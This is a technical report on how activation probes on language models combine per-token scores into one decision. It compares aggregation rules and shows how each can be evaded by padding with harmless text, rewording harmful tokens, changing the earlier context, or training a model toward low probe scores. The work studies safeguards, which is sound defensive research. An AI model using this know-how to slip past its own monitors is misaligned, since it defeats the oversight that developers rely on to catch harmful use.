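# How activation probes combine token scores, and how that affects their resistance to evasion

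## From token scores to one decision

An activation probe is a small classifier that developers attach to a large language model to detect some property of the text passing through it, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available Meta model with 80 layers, each activation holds 8,192 numbers. The probe takes an activation and returns a single number, the token score. A higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful.

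A text of a thousand tokens therefore has a thousand scores, but the developer needs one decision, whether to flag the text or let it through. The aggregation rule is the function that turns the scores into one number, for example by averaging them or taking the highest. Different rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same token scores.

Developers use probes mainly because they add little computation, since the model already has to compute its activations to answer. The Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

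### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these probes are linear, a design that Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2016. A linear probe has a weight vector **w**, with one weight for each number in the activation, and a constant b. The score of token t, whose activation is **x**ₜ, is

sₜ = **w**·**x**ₜ + b

The dot means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the products. Developers find **w** and b by collecting texts labeled harmful or harmless and adjusting them until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. Many systems then pass the score through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which converts it to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. A score of zero becomes 0.5.

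Probes differ in which activations they use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, whereas Cunningham, Wei and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one vector. Some probes also apply a small neural network before the linear step.

Once the aggregation rule has produced a score for the whole text, the system compares it with a threshold. The system flags texts that score above the threshold, and may then refuse the request, cut the answer short or send the text to a slower but better classifier. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the system flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that it misses, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share that it catches, or 1 minus the FNR. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and raises the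 FNR, so neither rate means much without the other.

One common way to report the trade-off is the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR), which is the share of harmful texts flagged when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless texts. Another is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

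AUROC can make a monitor look better than it would be in practice, because it includes performance at false positive rates of 30% or 60%, where nobody would let the monitor refuse requests on its own. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, those whose consequences could be serious, and report an average AUROC above 0.91. But at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of such conversations.

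But TPR at a single FPR is noisy. With 1,000 harmless test texts, the 1% threshold depends on the ten that happen to score highest. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a compromise, log-space AUROC. It covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

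Low false positive rates matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles a million texts a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor with a TPR of 90% catches 90 of these. At 1% FPR it also flags about 10,000 harmless texts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At 0.05% FPR it flags only about 500 harmless texts, and roughly one flag in seven is correct.

Published systems therefore set their thresholds to limit false alarms on ordinary traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds of their classifiers so that they refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind choose thresholds using a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a harmless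 cybersecurity question that resembles an attack counts less than half as much as a missed attack.

The acceptable FPR depends on what a flag triggers. In the final system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the two together refuse only 0.05% of traffic. A probe used as a first filter can run at a much looser threshold than one whose flags directly affect the user.

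### The aggregation rules

The simplest rule keeps only the score of the last token, sₙ in a text of n tokens. A language model computes each activation from the token itself and everything before it, so the final activation can carry information about the whole text. Each token's score therefore also depends on the preceding text, and the word "bomb" can score differently in a chemistry question and in a film review.

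Mean pooling averages all the scores:

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

For a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring the average gives the same number as scoring each token and then averaging the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scoring first has the practical advantage of leaving a score for every token, which researchers can display as a heat map. The median is similar to the mean, but takes the middle score after sorting, or the average of the middle two when the number of scores is even.

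Max pooling takes the highest score:

max = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

For max pooling, the order of pooling and scoring matters. Some researchers have instead taken the highest value in each position of the activation across all tokens, then applied the classifier to the resulting list. Take two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and a probe with weights (1, −1) and b = 0. The token scores are 3 and −3, so max pooling gives 3. Taking the highest value in each position first gives (3, 3), which scores 0, so the first token's high score is lost. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of pooling in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that it works poorly. In this report, max pooling always means taking the highest token score.

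The top-k mean averages the k highest scores, wherever they occur in the text. Setting k to 1 gives the maximum, and setting it to the number of scores gives the ordinary mean. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) first average scores over short windows, then take the mean of the eight highest window averages. This reduces the influence of a single high-scoring word on the result.

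The rolling-window rule asks for high scores that stand next to one another. It averages the scores over each run of w consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

window = the largest value of (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊w₋₁) / w over all starting points i

(The plain w is the length of the window, and the bold **w** is the weight vector.) McKenzie and colleagues, who call this rule "max of rolling means", knew of no earlier use of it for activation probes. Kramár and colleagues note that the idea has a long history in text classification. There is no agreed window length. McKenzie and colleagues use 40 tokens, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses 16.

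An exponential moving average (EMA) achieves something similar without fixed edges. It starts at zero, moves part of the way towards each new score, and reports the highest value it reaches:

E₀ = 0, Eₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·Eₜ₋₁, EMA score = max(E₁, …, Eₙ)

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced this rule for probes and set α to 0.5. The newest token has half of the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the next an eighth, so the last three tokens together have 87.5%. With α = 0.1, which He and colleagues use on top of their window averages, a token's weight takes about seven steps to halve instead of one.

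Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also apply the sigmoid to each token score before averaging, which limits how much one token can raise the average. After a harmless stretch with scores near 0, one token can raise it to at most 0.5, two in a row to 0.75 and three to 0.875. Kramár and colleagues write the same rule without the sigmoid, so the effect of one very high token score has no such limit.

All the rules so far fix in advance how much each position or rank counts. Softmax weighting lets the scores themselves set the weights:

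softmax score = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, where aₜ = exp(sₜ/φ) / (exp(s₁/φ) + … + exp(sₙ/φ))

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Higher-scoring tokens get more weight, and the temperature φ controls how much more. The result approaches the maximum score as φ shrinks towards zero and the mean score as φ grows. McKenzie and colleagues set φ to 5 and, to their knowledge, were again the first to use the rule for activation probes.

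Attention pooling separates how much a token counts from how harmful it looks. The probe learns two vectors, a query **q** and a value vector **v**. The value vector gives the token scores, and the query gives the weights:

attention score = a₁(**v**·**x**₁) + … + aₙ(**v**·**x**ₙ), where aₜ = exp(**q**·**x**ₜ) / (exp(**q**·**x**₁) + … + exp(**q**·**x**ₙ))

Kantamneni and colleagues were the first to use this form, in a side experiment in a paper on another subject. Several of the earlier rules are special cases of it. A query of all zeros weights every token equally, which gives the mean, and a query equal to **v**/φ gives softmax weighting.

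Researchers at EleutherAI extended the design to several heads, each with its own query and values, and summed the heads' results. They also gave each head a learned preference for early or late positions. If the preference for late positions is infinitely strong, the rule uses only the last token.

Kramár and colleagues proposed two further rules for long inputs. In both, a small neural network first transforms each activation **x**ₜ into a new vector **y**ₜ. MultiMax then drops the attention weights and takes the highest score in each head separately:

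MultiMax = max over t of (**v**₁·**y**ₜ) + … + max over t of (**v**ₕ·**y**ₜ), for h heads

Different heads may have their highest scores at different tokens, so the sum can combine evidence from distant parts of a text. Their other rule applies attention pooling within a rolling window. It computes an attention-weighted average for each run of w tokens, with weights that add up to 1 within the window, then takes the highest average. By default, they use ten-token windows and ten heads.

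### One sentence under five rules

An invented example shows how far apart the rules can lie. Take the sentence "Book me a table, steal her wallet, then order dessert", count each word as one token and ignore the commas. Suppose that a probe gives the ten words these scores:

−2, −1, −3, −2, **5, 3, 4**, −1, −3, −2

The three high scores belong to "steal her wallet". For comparison, suppose "bring her flowers" replaces that phrase, with each new word scoring −2, and the other seven scores stay the same.

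For attention pooling, the example also needs a query **q**. Suppose **q**·**x**ₜ is 2 for each word of "steal her wallet" and 0 for every other word in either sentence. Each of those three words then gets a weight of about 0.25, and each of the other seven words in that sentence gets about 0.03. In the harmless sentence, all ten words get equal weight.

| Rule | "steal her wallet" | "bring her flowers" |
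|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Max | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Three-token window | 4.0 | −1.7 |
| EMA (α = 0.5, no sigmoid) | 3.1 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 2.6 | −2.0 |

With a threshold of zero, the mean misses the theft and the other four rules catch it. But each rule needs its own threshold, and at −1 the mean would also separate these two sentences. The important measure is the gap between the columns, which for the mean is 1.8 in a text of ten words and would shrink as the harmless part grew. The gap for the maximum is 6, but one stray high score in the harmless sentence would close it.

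The EMA rises over the harmful words, from 1.5 at "steal" to 2.25 at "her" and 3.1 at "wallet", and then falls. Its value for the harmless sentence is an artefact of starting at zero, because the average is highest at the first word, when it has only begun to fall.

The attention result depends on the query. If the same extra weight went to "then order dessert", the score would be −1.4, well below the mean, even though no token score had changed. Softmax weighting has no separate query that could favor the wrong tokens, but its result depends heavily on the temperature φ, falling from 4.5 at φ = 1 to 1.7 at φ = 5.

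### Training rules, run-time rules and streaming

Developers often train a probe under one rule and run it under another. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues train their exponential moving average (EMA) probe as an ordinary mean probe, which lets them store one average activation per text, and switch to the EMA only at run time. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues train with averages over windows of 16 tokens and also run the probe with an EMA. They use the EMA for convenience, because the system then has to keep only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

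Such a switch can reduce a probe's performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) takes weight vectors fitted to last-token activations, uses them to score every token, and keeps the maximum. In every case, AUROC was lower than when only the last token was scored. This shows that weights fitted at one position may not suit others, so a test result applies to a specific combination of training rule and running rule. The experiment did not include vectors fitted to all token positions, so it does not show that max pooling is a poor rule in general.

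Timing also limits which scores a monitor can combine. A monitor that checks only the user's prompt, like those of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues and of Kramár and colleagues, has the whole prompt before it must give an answer. A streaming monitor scores the model's reply as the model writes it and can stop the reply partway. At token 50, it has only the first 50 scores to combine.

A streaming monitor checks its score against the threshold repeatedly and acts the first time the score is too high, so its decision depends on the highest value the score reaches. In the example sentence, the running mean climbs to 0.57 at "wallet" and then sinks to −0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, a streaming monitor would stop the text at the seventh word, whereas a monitor that waited for the end would let it pass. Repeated checking also gives harmless texts more chances to cross the threshold. The running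 maximum is an exception because it never falls, so both monitors would make the same decision.

He and colleagues class the mean, softmax and attention probes in their comparison as methods that need the full exchange. That is a statement about how people train and use them more than about what is possible to compute. Kramár and colleagues show that attention pooling can follow a text token by token at little cost. Each head keeps its current average A and the running total Z of the exponentials exp(**q**·**y**ₜ). When a new token arrives, the system adds that token's exponential to Z, divides the exponential by the new total to get a weight β, and moves the average:

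new A = A + β·(value of the new token − A)

The result exactly equals the attention score of the text so far. The mean needs just as little memory, a running sum and a count, but an exact median generally requires storing every earlier score.

The harder problem with streaming is the labels. Training data usually have one label per exchange, so when a harmful exchange has a harmless opening, the probe learns to score the opening as harmful too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed their training loss to address this.

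### Three sources of missed detections

A harmful text can score below the threshold for different reasons, and a rule that helps with one may not help with another.

Ordinary variation in text can change a probe's score even when nobody is trying to evade it. People make typing errors, write in several languages, joke, and paste in long documents. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that a single mistyped letter can rotate the activation at that token by about 50 degrees on average, even though the model usually still interprets the request correctly. The effect fades within roughly ten tokens, so whether it harms the final score depends on where the error falls and which tokens the rule counts. Researchers can measure this kind of failure reasonably well on a fixed test set if the set includes the relevant variation.

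A user may also choose words to avoid detection. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about a hundred difficult prompts by hand and found that ethical-sounding language, as in "responsible money laundering", can make their probe fail, and that a harmful request inside a harmless one can get a lower score. The text alone does not always show whether unusual wording is accidental or deliberate, since someone can make typing errors on purpose, as David and colleagues point out. Unlike a careless typist, a determined user learns from a refusal, tries again and keeps whatever worked. A fixed set of old attacks cannot reproduce this adaptation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, since the people whose attacks they used for testing had been attacking other models and had no access to the probes.

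The remaining source is a change in the model itself. A probe's weights stay fixed after training, but developers keep training the language model and customers fine-tune it. Each round of training can change the activations, so the same sentence may get different token scores in different versions of the model. This shift may be a side effect or the result of training that rewards the model for low probe scores.

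He et al. ran their probe without retraining on models fine-tuned to understand ciphers, and AUROC remained high. However, the fine-tuning was not designed to defeat the probe, so the result provides little evidence about training that is. A better aggregation rule can offer only limited help against such training. It can recover a harmful passage diluted by a long harmless text, because the high token scores are still there. But if training has lowered the harmful tokens' scores until they look like the rest, no way of combining the scores can restore the difference.

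## What lowers each rule's score

Some of the reasons to prefer one aggregation rule over another are arithmetic, as an invented example shows. Suppose a harmful request consists of 20 consecutive tokens that each score +4, while every harmless token scores −2. For now, the example assumes that surrounding text doesn't change a token's score. The monitor flags a text when its combined score is above 0. On its own, the request scores +4 under the mean, the maximum and attention pooling. The three rules give different scores when harmless text surrounds the request or when some of the 20 token scores fall.

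### Adding harmless text

With m harmless tokens added, the mean is

mean = (20 × 4 − 2m) / (20 + m)

This reaches 0 at m = 40, when the harmful tokens make up a third of the text. The same third turns up in every rule that averages. If the harmful tokens carry a share f of the total weight, the score is 4f − 2(1 − f), or 6f − 2, which is 0 when f is one third. What differs between the rules is how much harmless text it takes to push the share down that far. (The median isn't a weighted average of this kind and does worse than the mean: 21 harmless tokens bring it down to −2, because they are then the majority.)

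In attention pooling, a token's weight depends on its weight logit, **q**·**x**ₜ. Suppose the weight logit is 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for harmless ones, so that a harmful token counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as a harmless one. With 20 harmful tokens, their share of the total weight falls to a third at about 5,900 harmless tokens, compared with 40 if all tokens counted equally. Learned weights therefore increase the amount of harmless text needed to dilute the score by a factor of 148, but enough harmless text still dilutes it.

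Softmax weighting lies between the two or beyond attention, depending on its temperature φ. The harmful and harmless tokens' scores differ by 6, so a harmful token counts exp(6/φ) times as much as a harmless one. At φ = 5, the value that McKenzie and colleagues use, a harmful token counts only 3.3 times as much, and about 130 harmless tokens bring the score to 0. At φ = 1, it takes about 16,000 harmless tokens.

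A limit of 5,900 tokens is low for models that accept a million. With a million harmless tokens, the gap between the weight logits would have to be about 10.1 instead of 5 to keep the attention score from falling below 0. Each tenfold increase in harmless text adds 2.3 to the required gap. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general form of this for the attention layers inside language models, which use the same formula. A relevant token's lead over the other tokens has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length to guarantee it a fixed share of the weight in the worst case.

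Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the logits stay within fixed bounds, each token's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows. They also measured the spread between the highest and lowest logit in the attention heads of two Gemma models processing a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The averages were 5.7 and 5.8, so the example's gap of 5 is realistic. But single heads ranged from 0.09 to 32.7, and a gap of 14.8, the largest spread in the smaller model, would put the limit above 100 million harmless tokens. These figures are only a rough guide to how an attention probe would behave, because it learns its own query. In practice, Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes trained on short texts missed most attacks in very long inputs.

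The maximum stays at +4 no matter how much harmless text there is, which is why Kramár and colleagues replaced attention weights with a maximum in MultiMax. The highest value of the exponential moving average (EMA) can also rise above 0 after a long harmless stretch. With α = 0.5, a single harmful token after that stretch raises the average from −2 to +1. With α = 0.1, it takes four in a row to get above 0.

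The score from a ten-token window also stays at +4, because some windows contain only harmful tokens. But each window's score is still a mean, so the one-third limit applies inside the window. Four harmful tokens out of ten give a score of 0.4, and three give −0.2. The score therefore also depends on the window's length. The 40-token window used by McKenzie and colleagues would cover the whole request plus 20 harmless tokens and score 1.0, while a window of more than 60 tokens would score below zero and miss the request.

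The rule's score also falls when the harmful tokens are spread out. If no run of ten tokens contains more than three of them, the ten-token window scores at most −0.2, even if the text has hundreds of harmful tokens. Kramár and colleagues proposed using attention inside the window, which reduces this effect. With a gap of 5, one harmful token among nine harmless ones gets 94% of the weight in its window and raises the average to about 3.7.

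### Changing individual tokens

Different wording can lower the scores of the harmful tokens, which dilution leaves unchanged. The effect then depends on how much the combined score relies on any one token. Wang, Li and Metze (2018) worked this out in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* for detectors of sounds such as car horns, which score each moment of a recording and combine the scores by similar rules. Lowering one of n scores by 1 lowers the mean by 1/n. It lowers the maximum by up to 1 if that score was the only highest one, and otherwise not at all. Under attention pooling, it lowers the result by the token's weight.

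The request and 30 harmless tokens total 50 tokens. Their mean score is 0.4, with each token's score weighted by 1/50. Under attention pooling, each harmful token has a weight of about 0.05 and each harmless one about 0.0003. The maximum score is +4, and because 20 tokens tie for it, lowering the score of any one of them doesn't change the maximum.

The last column of the table shows how many of the 20 harmful token scores would have to drop from +4 to −2 before the monitor stopped flagging this 50-token text. The column before it shows the dilution limits for the request when all 20 scores stay at +4.

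| Rule | Effect of lowering one score by 1 | Harmless tokens that bring the score to 0 | Harmful tokens that must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/n | 40 | 4 |
| Softmax (φ = 5) | Depends on the score itself | About 130 | 14 |
| Attention | The token's weight | About 5,900 | 14 to 20 |
| Ten-token window | Up to 1/10 in the highest window, otherwise 0 | No number is enough | 14 |
| EMA (α = 0.5) | Up to 1/2 at the peak, 1/4 one token earlier, and so on | No number is enough | 20 |
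| Maximum | Up to 1 for a single highest token, otherwise 0 | No number is enough | 20 |

The mean is already close to the threshold, so changing four tokens is enough. The window needs at least 14 changes, and 14 are enough only if the remaining six harmful tokens are far enough apart. For attention, the number depends on whether reworded tokens keep their extra weight. If they lose it, a single unchanged harmful token still dominates the average, so all 20 must change. If they keep it while scoring −2, they pull the average down and 14 changes are enough.

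Counting tokens understates one weakness of the mean, which is that a single very low score can cancel several high ones. In this example, the mean falls to 0 if the token scores drop by a total of 20 points. One token could cause this alone by falling from +4 to −16, since a linear probe's scores have no lower limit. Applying the sigmoid to each token score before averaging removes this problem, because no score can then go below 0. The maximum depends only on the highest score, so very low scores don't affect it.

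Attention pooling has a corresponding weakness in its weights. If just one of the 30 harmless tokens had a weight logit of 9 instead of 0, it would outweigh all 20 harmful tokens together, and the score would fall to about −0.4. The table's figure of 5,900 therefore holds only if the query gives low weight to every kind of harmless text, including kinds absent from the training data.

Softmax weighting can behave oddly because raising a token's score also raises its weight. At φ = 1, if a harmless token's score in the example rises slightly from −2, the combined score falls, because a token that is still far below the average gets more weight. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in a related rule that weights each score by its own value. There, slightly raising a score that is less than half the combined score lowers the combined score.

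### Text before and after the request

So far we have assumed that a token's score doesn't depend on its context. In a real language model, each activation depends on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier tokens' scores.

For max pooling, a guarantee follows. If M is the highest score in the original text, then after any addition at the end

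new maximum = max(M, highest score in the added text) ≥ M

Adding text cannot lower the score under the running maximum, the rolling window, the highest value of the EMA, MultiMax or attention within windows, because each takes the highest of a set of values and new text only adds to the set. The mean of the k highest scores cannot fall either, once the text has at least k tokens. Adding text can lower the score under the mean, softmax weighting or attention over the whole text. It can also lower the score under the last-token rule, which discards the old score as soon as a new token arrives. The new token's activation may still carry information about the request, but this is not guaranteed.

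A streaming monitor has some of this protection under any rule, because it acts the first time the score crosses the threshold. If the request comes first, the running mean is +4 after 20 tokens, and the monitor stops the text before any dilution begins. If 40 harmless tokens come first, the running mean is −2 when the request begins and rises only to 0 by its end. In either case, the running maximum crosses the threshold at the first harmful token.

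Earlier text can change the scores of the harmful tokens themselves, because the model uses it in computing every later activation. The 20 harmful tokens might score +4 after one opening and −1 after another, which would lower the score under every rule, including the maximum. No aggregation rule limits how large this effect can be. Developers wouldn't want to remove it, because context often determines whether a sentence is harmful. For a monitor that reads only the model's reply, the entire conversation before the reply counts as earlier text.

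Dilution can also happen inside the model, before the probe computes any scores. *LongGuard* (2026) found this in guardrail models, which are language models that classify texts as safe or unsafe. As the amount of harmless text grew, the token used for the final decision attended less to the unsafe part. Max pooling would preserve a score of +4 in a very long text, but we would have to measure whether the harmful tokens still score +4 there.

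### When every score falls

Suppose every token's score in a text falls by the same amount c, while the weight logits stay the same. The mean, the maximum and the window average all fall by c. Attention pooling also falls by c, because its weights add up to 1. So does softmax weighting, because subtracting c from every score multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels out. The EMA falls by almost exactly c after the first few tokens. MultiMax falls by c for each head whose scores have dropped, so its total drop may be larger than c.

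In the example, a fall of 5 leaves the harmful tokens at −1 and the harmless ones at −7. Every rule in the table then misses the request, even with no harmless text around it. A weighted average can never exceed the highest score it averages, so if every token scores below 0, the mean, a window and attention all give a result below a threshold of 0. The choice of rule protects only against dilution and against changes that leave some harmful tokens scoring high.

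If the scores of harmless texts also fall by c, the developer can restore every decision by lowering the threshold by c. Both could fall equally when an update to the language model shifts all its activations in one direction. But if only harmful texts score lower, a lower threshold starts to flag harmless ones. Training that rewards a model for low probe scores on harmful texts makes this second outcome more likely.

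Using the same threshold for every rule also makes max pooling look more effective than it would be in practice. Harmless texts occasionally contain high token scores, and a developer would have to set the threshold for max pooling above most of them. If that threshold were 4.5, max pooling would miss the example request at any length.

### Precedents in other fields

The idea that one bad part makes the whole bad predates activation probes. In 1997, Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez introduced multiple-instance learning to predict which drug molecules bind to a target protein. A molecule can take many shapes and counts as a binder if at least one of them binds, but the laboratory result doesn't show which one did. The molecule is called a bag and its shapes are called instances. A bag is positive if at least one instance is positive, and negative otherwise. A text with one harmful passage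 fits this description, with tokens as instances, and max pooling applies the same rule by giving the text the score of its highest-scoring token.

Even so, max pooling may not be the best rule to train with. Wang and colleagues compared five rules for training a sound detector on ten-second recordings, and max pooling was the worst at identifying which sounds a recording contained. Its F₁ score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 45.3%, while the others scored 48.5% to 50.0%. The researchers point out that with max pooling, only one moment of each recording affects training, so the detector can easily miss other occurrences of the same sound.

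*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) shows that taking the mean can weaken the training signal when few tokens carry evidence. Its classifier detects factual errors in language models' answers by taking the highest value of each of many learned features across the tokens, a design close to MultiMax. The paper proves that if only s of T tokens carry evidence, the squared gradient, which measures how strongly an example affects the classifier during training, is larger under this rule than under the mean by a factor of order (T/s)². For a 20-token passage in a text of 2,000 tokens, the factor is of order 10,000. The proof assumes that all other tokens contribute nothing to the features, and it does not show that max pooling trains faster overall.

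The one-bad-instance assumption also doesn't suit every target. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens, so there is less reason to score it by its highest-scoring token.

Spam filters provided an early test against simulated evasion. Spammers had learned to pad their messages with words common in legitimate email, which diluted the evidence of spam. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) split each email into parts and classified it as spam if at least one part was spam. They trained the filters on ordinary email, then added up to 500 legitimate-looking words to half of the spam messages in the test set. With the threshold set so that 90% of flagged messages were spam, the share of spam caught by an ordinary logistic regression filter fell from 98.6%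 to 56.7%. The best multiple-instance filter, which grouped words by how typical of spam they were, fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%.

The filters' resistance also depended on how they split each email. A filter that cut messages in half fell from 97.2% to 67.3%, and to 50.6% when the added words were spread out so that both halves contained many of them. A rolling window has the same limitation when no window contains enough harmful tokens. When the added words came from the exact list the filters used, Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters, including the best, defeated for practical purposes.

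They also tried ignoring every word that wasn't typical of spam. Padding then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7% of the spam. Malware researchers later deliberately accepted a lower detection rate in exchange for resistance to padding. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built a monotone classifier, whose score can never fall when an input feature rises. They kept only features that a malware author can easily add but not easily remove. For example, a program can import a library it doesn't need, but it can't simply drop one it does need. Adding content to a detected program therefore cannot help it evade detection.

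The guarantee reduced detection. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier with all features. Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either classifier flagged it. One such combination detected 73% of malware at about the same false positive rate. Its monotone part caught 56% of malware by itself, and adding content to those programs could not hide them.

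Microsoft, inspired by this research, deployed its first monotone models in the Defender antivirus service in late 2018. They detected less malware overall than the existing models, so Microsoft ran them alongside those models and combined the results. By 2019 it had three monotone models, one of which blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

The closest precedent for a running maximum comes from researchers at the security company Kaspersky. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that scores the log of a program's actions line by line while the program runs, much as a streaming monitor scores a reply. The researchers' earlier model combined features by minimum, maximum and average. They kept only the maximum because its result cannot fall when new lines arrive. On complete logs, the unconstrained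 model had an AUROC of 0.999998, against 0.987 to 0.994 for the monotone versions. But when they used the highest score reached at any point in the log, as a monitor that can interrupt a program has to, the unconstrained model's AUROC fell to 0.511, barely better than chance, while the monotone versions' results did not change. The unconstrained model had learned to rely on signs that a program was harmless, which often appear only later in the log.

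*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tested classifiers that could not use any feature as evidence that a file was harmless. Adding harmless features had let every test file past a model based on short byte sequences, but it had no effect once the model was constrained this way. With the same constraint, a neural network called MalConv should in theory have been just as secure against content added at the end of a file, but some files still got through. MalConv had learned to treat the filler after the end of a file as slightly malicious, so replacing that filler with added content could make a file look less malicious.

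*Mal2GCN* (2021), a malware detector with two neural networks in sequence, was fully robust to added harmless code only when its developers constrained both networks. A probe with max pooling is monotone only in its final step. The language model before it has no such constraint, so earlier text can lower a harmful token's score. A learned layer after the maximum can also break monotonicity. In Fujikawa and Sato's design, the last layer can give a feature a negative weight, and then even text added at the end can lower the score.

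## Why sensitive rules raise more false alarms

The rules that resist dilution react to a few high scores wherever they occur. For the same reason they flag more harmless text, because every extra token is another chance for a stray high score. Suppose a monitor uses max pooling, and each token of a harmless text has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The text escapes a false alarm only if all T of its tokens stay below the threshold, so

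probability of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If p, the chance that a single harmless token triggers a false alarm, is one in a million, the monitor flags about 0.03% of harmless texts with 300 tokens, 0.3% of those with 3,000 and 59% of those with 900,000. Published tests cover all three lengths. The general high-stakes conversations in He et al. average about 300 tokens, and the exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons average about 3,000. The long harmless texts in Kramár et al. average more than 900,000.

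A threshold that works on short texts can therefore raise far too many false alarms on long ones. If it flags a share q of harmless texts, it flags 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ of harmless texts that are k times as long. An FPR of 0.1% at 300 tokens becomes 1% at 3,000 tokens and 95% at 900,000. With the mean, by contrast, false alarms become rarer as texts get longer, because independent errors cancel.

### How the highest score grows with length

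How far the threshold has to rise depends on how the scores of harmless tokens vary. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and measure every score from the harmless average. The expected highest of T scores is then at most σ√(2 ln T), where ln is the natural logarithm. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025), a paper on decision-making algorithms, includes a short proof. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δ times the highest score is no larger than the sum of the exponentials of δ times each score. Taking expectations and logarithms gives

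expected maximum ≤ (ln T)/δ + σ²δ/2

The right-hand side is smallest at δ = √(2 ln T)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln T). The proof doesn't require the scores to be independent, so the bound also holds when they are correlated.

The limit is 3.4σ for 300 tokens, 4.0σ for 3,000 and 5.2σ for 900,000. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks, includes a more exact formula for independent scores, which gives about 2.9σ, 3.6σ and 4.9σ. By either formula, the typical highest score rises by about 1.9σ from the shortest text to the longest.

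For an FPR of 1% on texts of 300 tokens, the threshold has to be about 4.0σ. The highest score in a harmless text of 900,000 tokens is on average well above that, so an FPR of 1% requires a threshold of about 5.6σ. The increase is only 1.6σ for a text 3,000 times as long because the tail of a normal distribution thins out so quickly. If the probability of a high score fell only exponentially, the same change in length would require an increase of 8σ.

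MultiMax adds up the highest scores of several heads, and each of these tends to rise with text length. With ten heads, each with standard deviation σ, the expected total rises by about 19σ between 300 and 900,000 tokens, ten times the rise for one head. The variation between harmless texts of the same length is only about 3.2 times as large as for one head, if the heads vary independently. A threshold set just above the scores of short harmless texts is therefore far below the scores of long ones.

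### What averaging removes

Averaging token scores before taking the maximum reduces the noise. If the scores vary independently, averaging over w tokens cuts the variance to 1/w of the original, so a 16-token window cuts the standard deviation to a quarter. For an EMA with weight α, the variance falls to α/(2 − α) of the original once the effect of the starting value has faded. That is 1/3 at α = 0.5, the same as for a three-token window, and 1/19 at α = 0.1.

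Windows also offer fewer independent chances for a false alarm. Walther (2021) explains in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* that neighboring windows share most of their tokens, so a text of T tokens behaves as if it had only about T/w separate windows. The highest 16-token average in 900,000 harmless tokens is therefore around 1.2σ, compared with 5.2σ for the highest single score by the same approximation.

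These figures are too optimistic for language models, because neighboring tokens share most of their context and their errors tend to be similar. The table shows how much of the variance remains if the correlation between scores is 0.8 for neighboring tokens, 0.64 for tokens two apart, and so on.

| Rule | Independent scores | Correlated scores |
|---|---|---|
| EMA (α = 0.5) | 33% | 78% |
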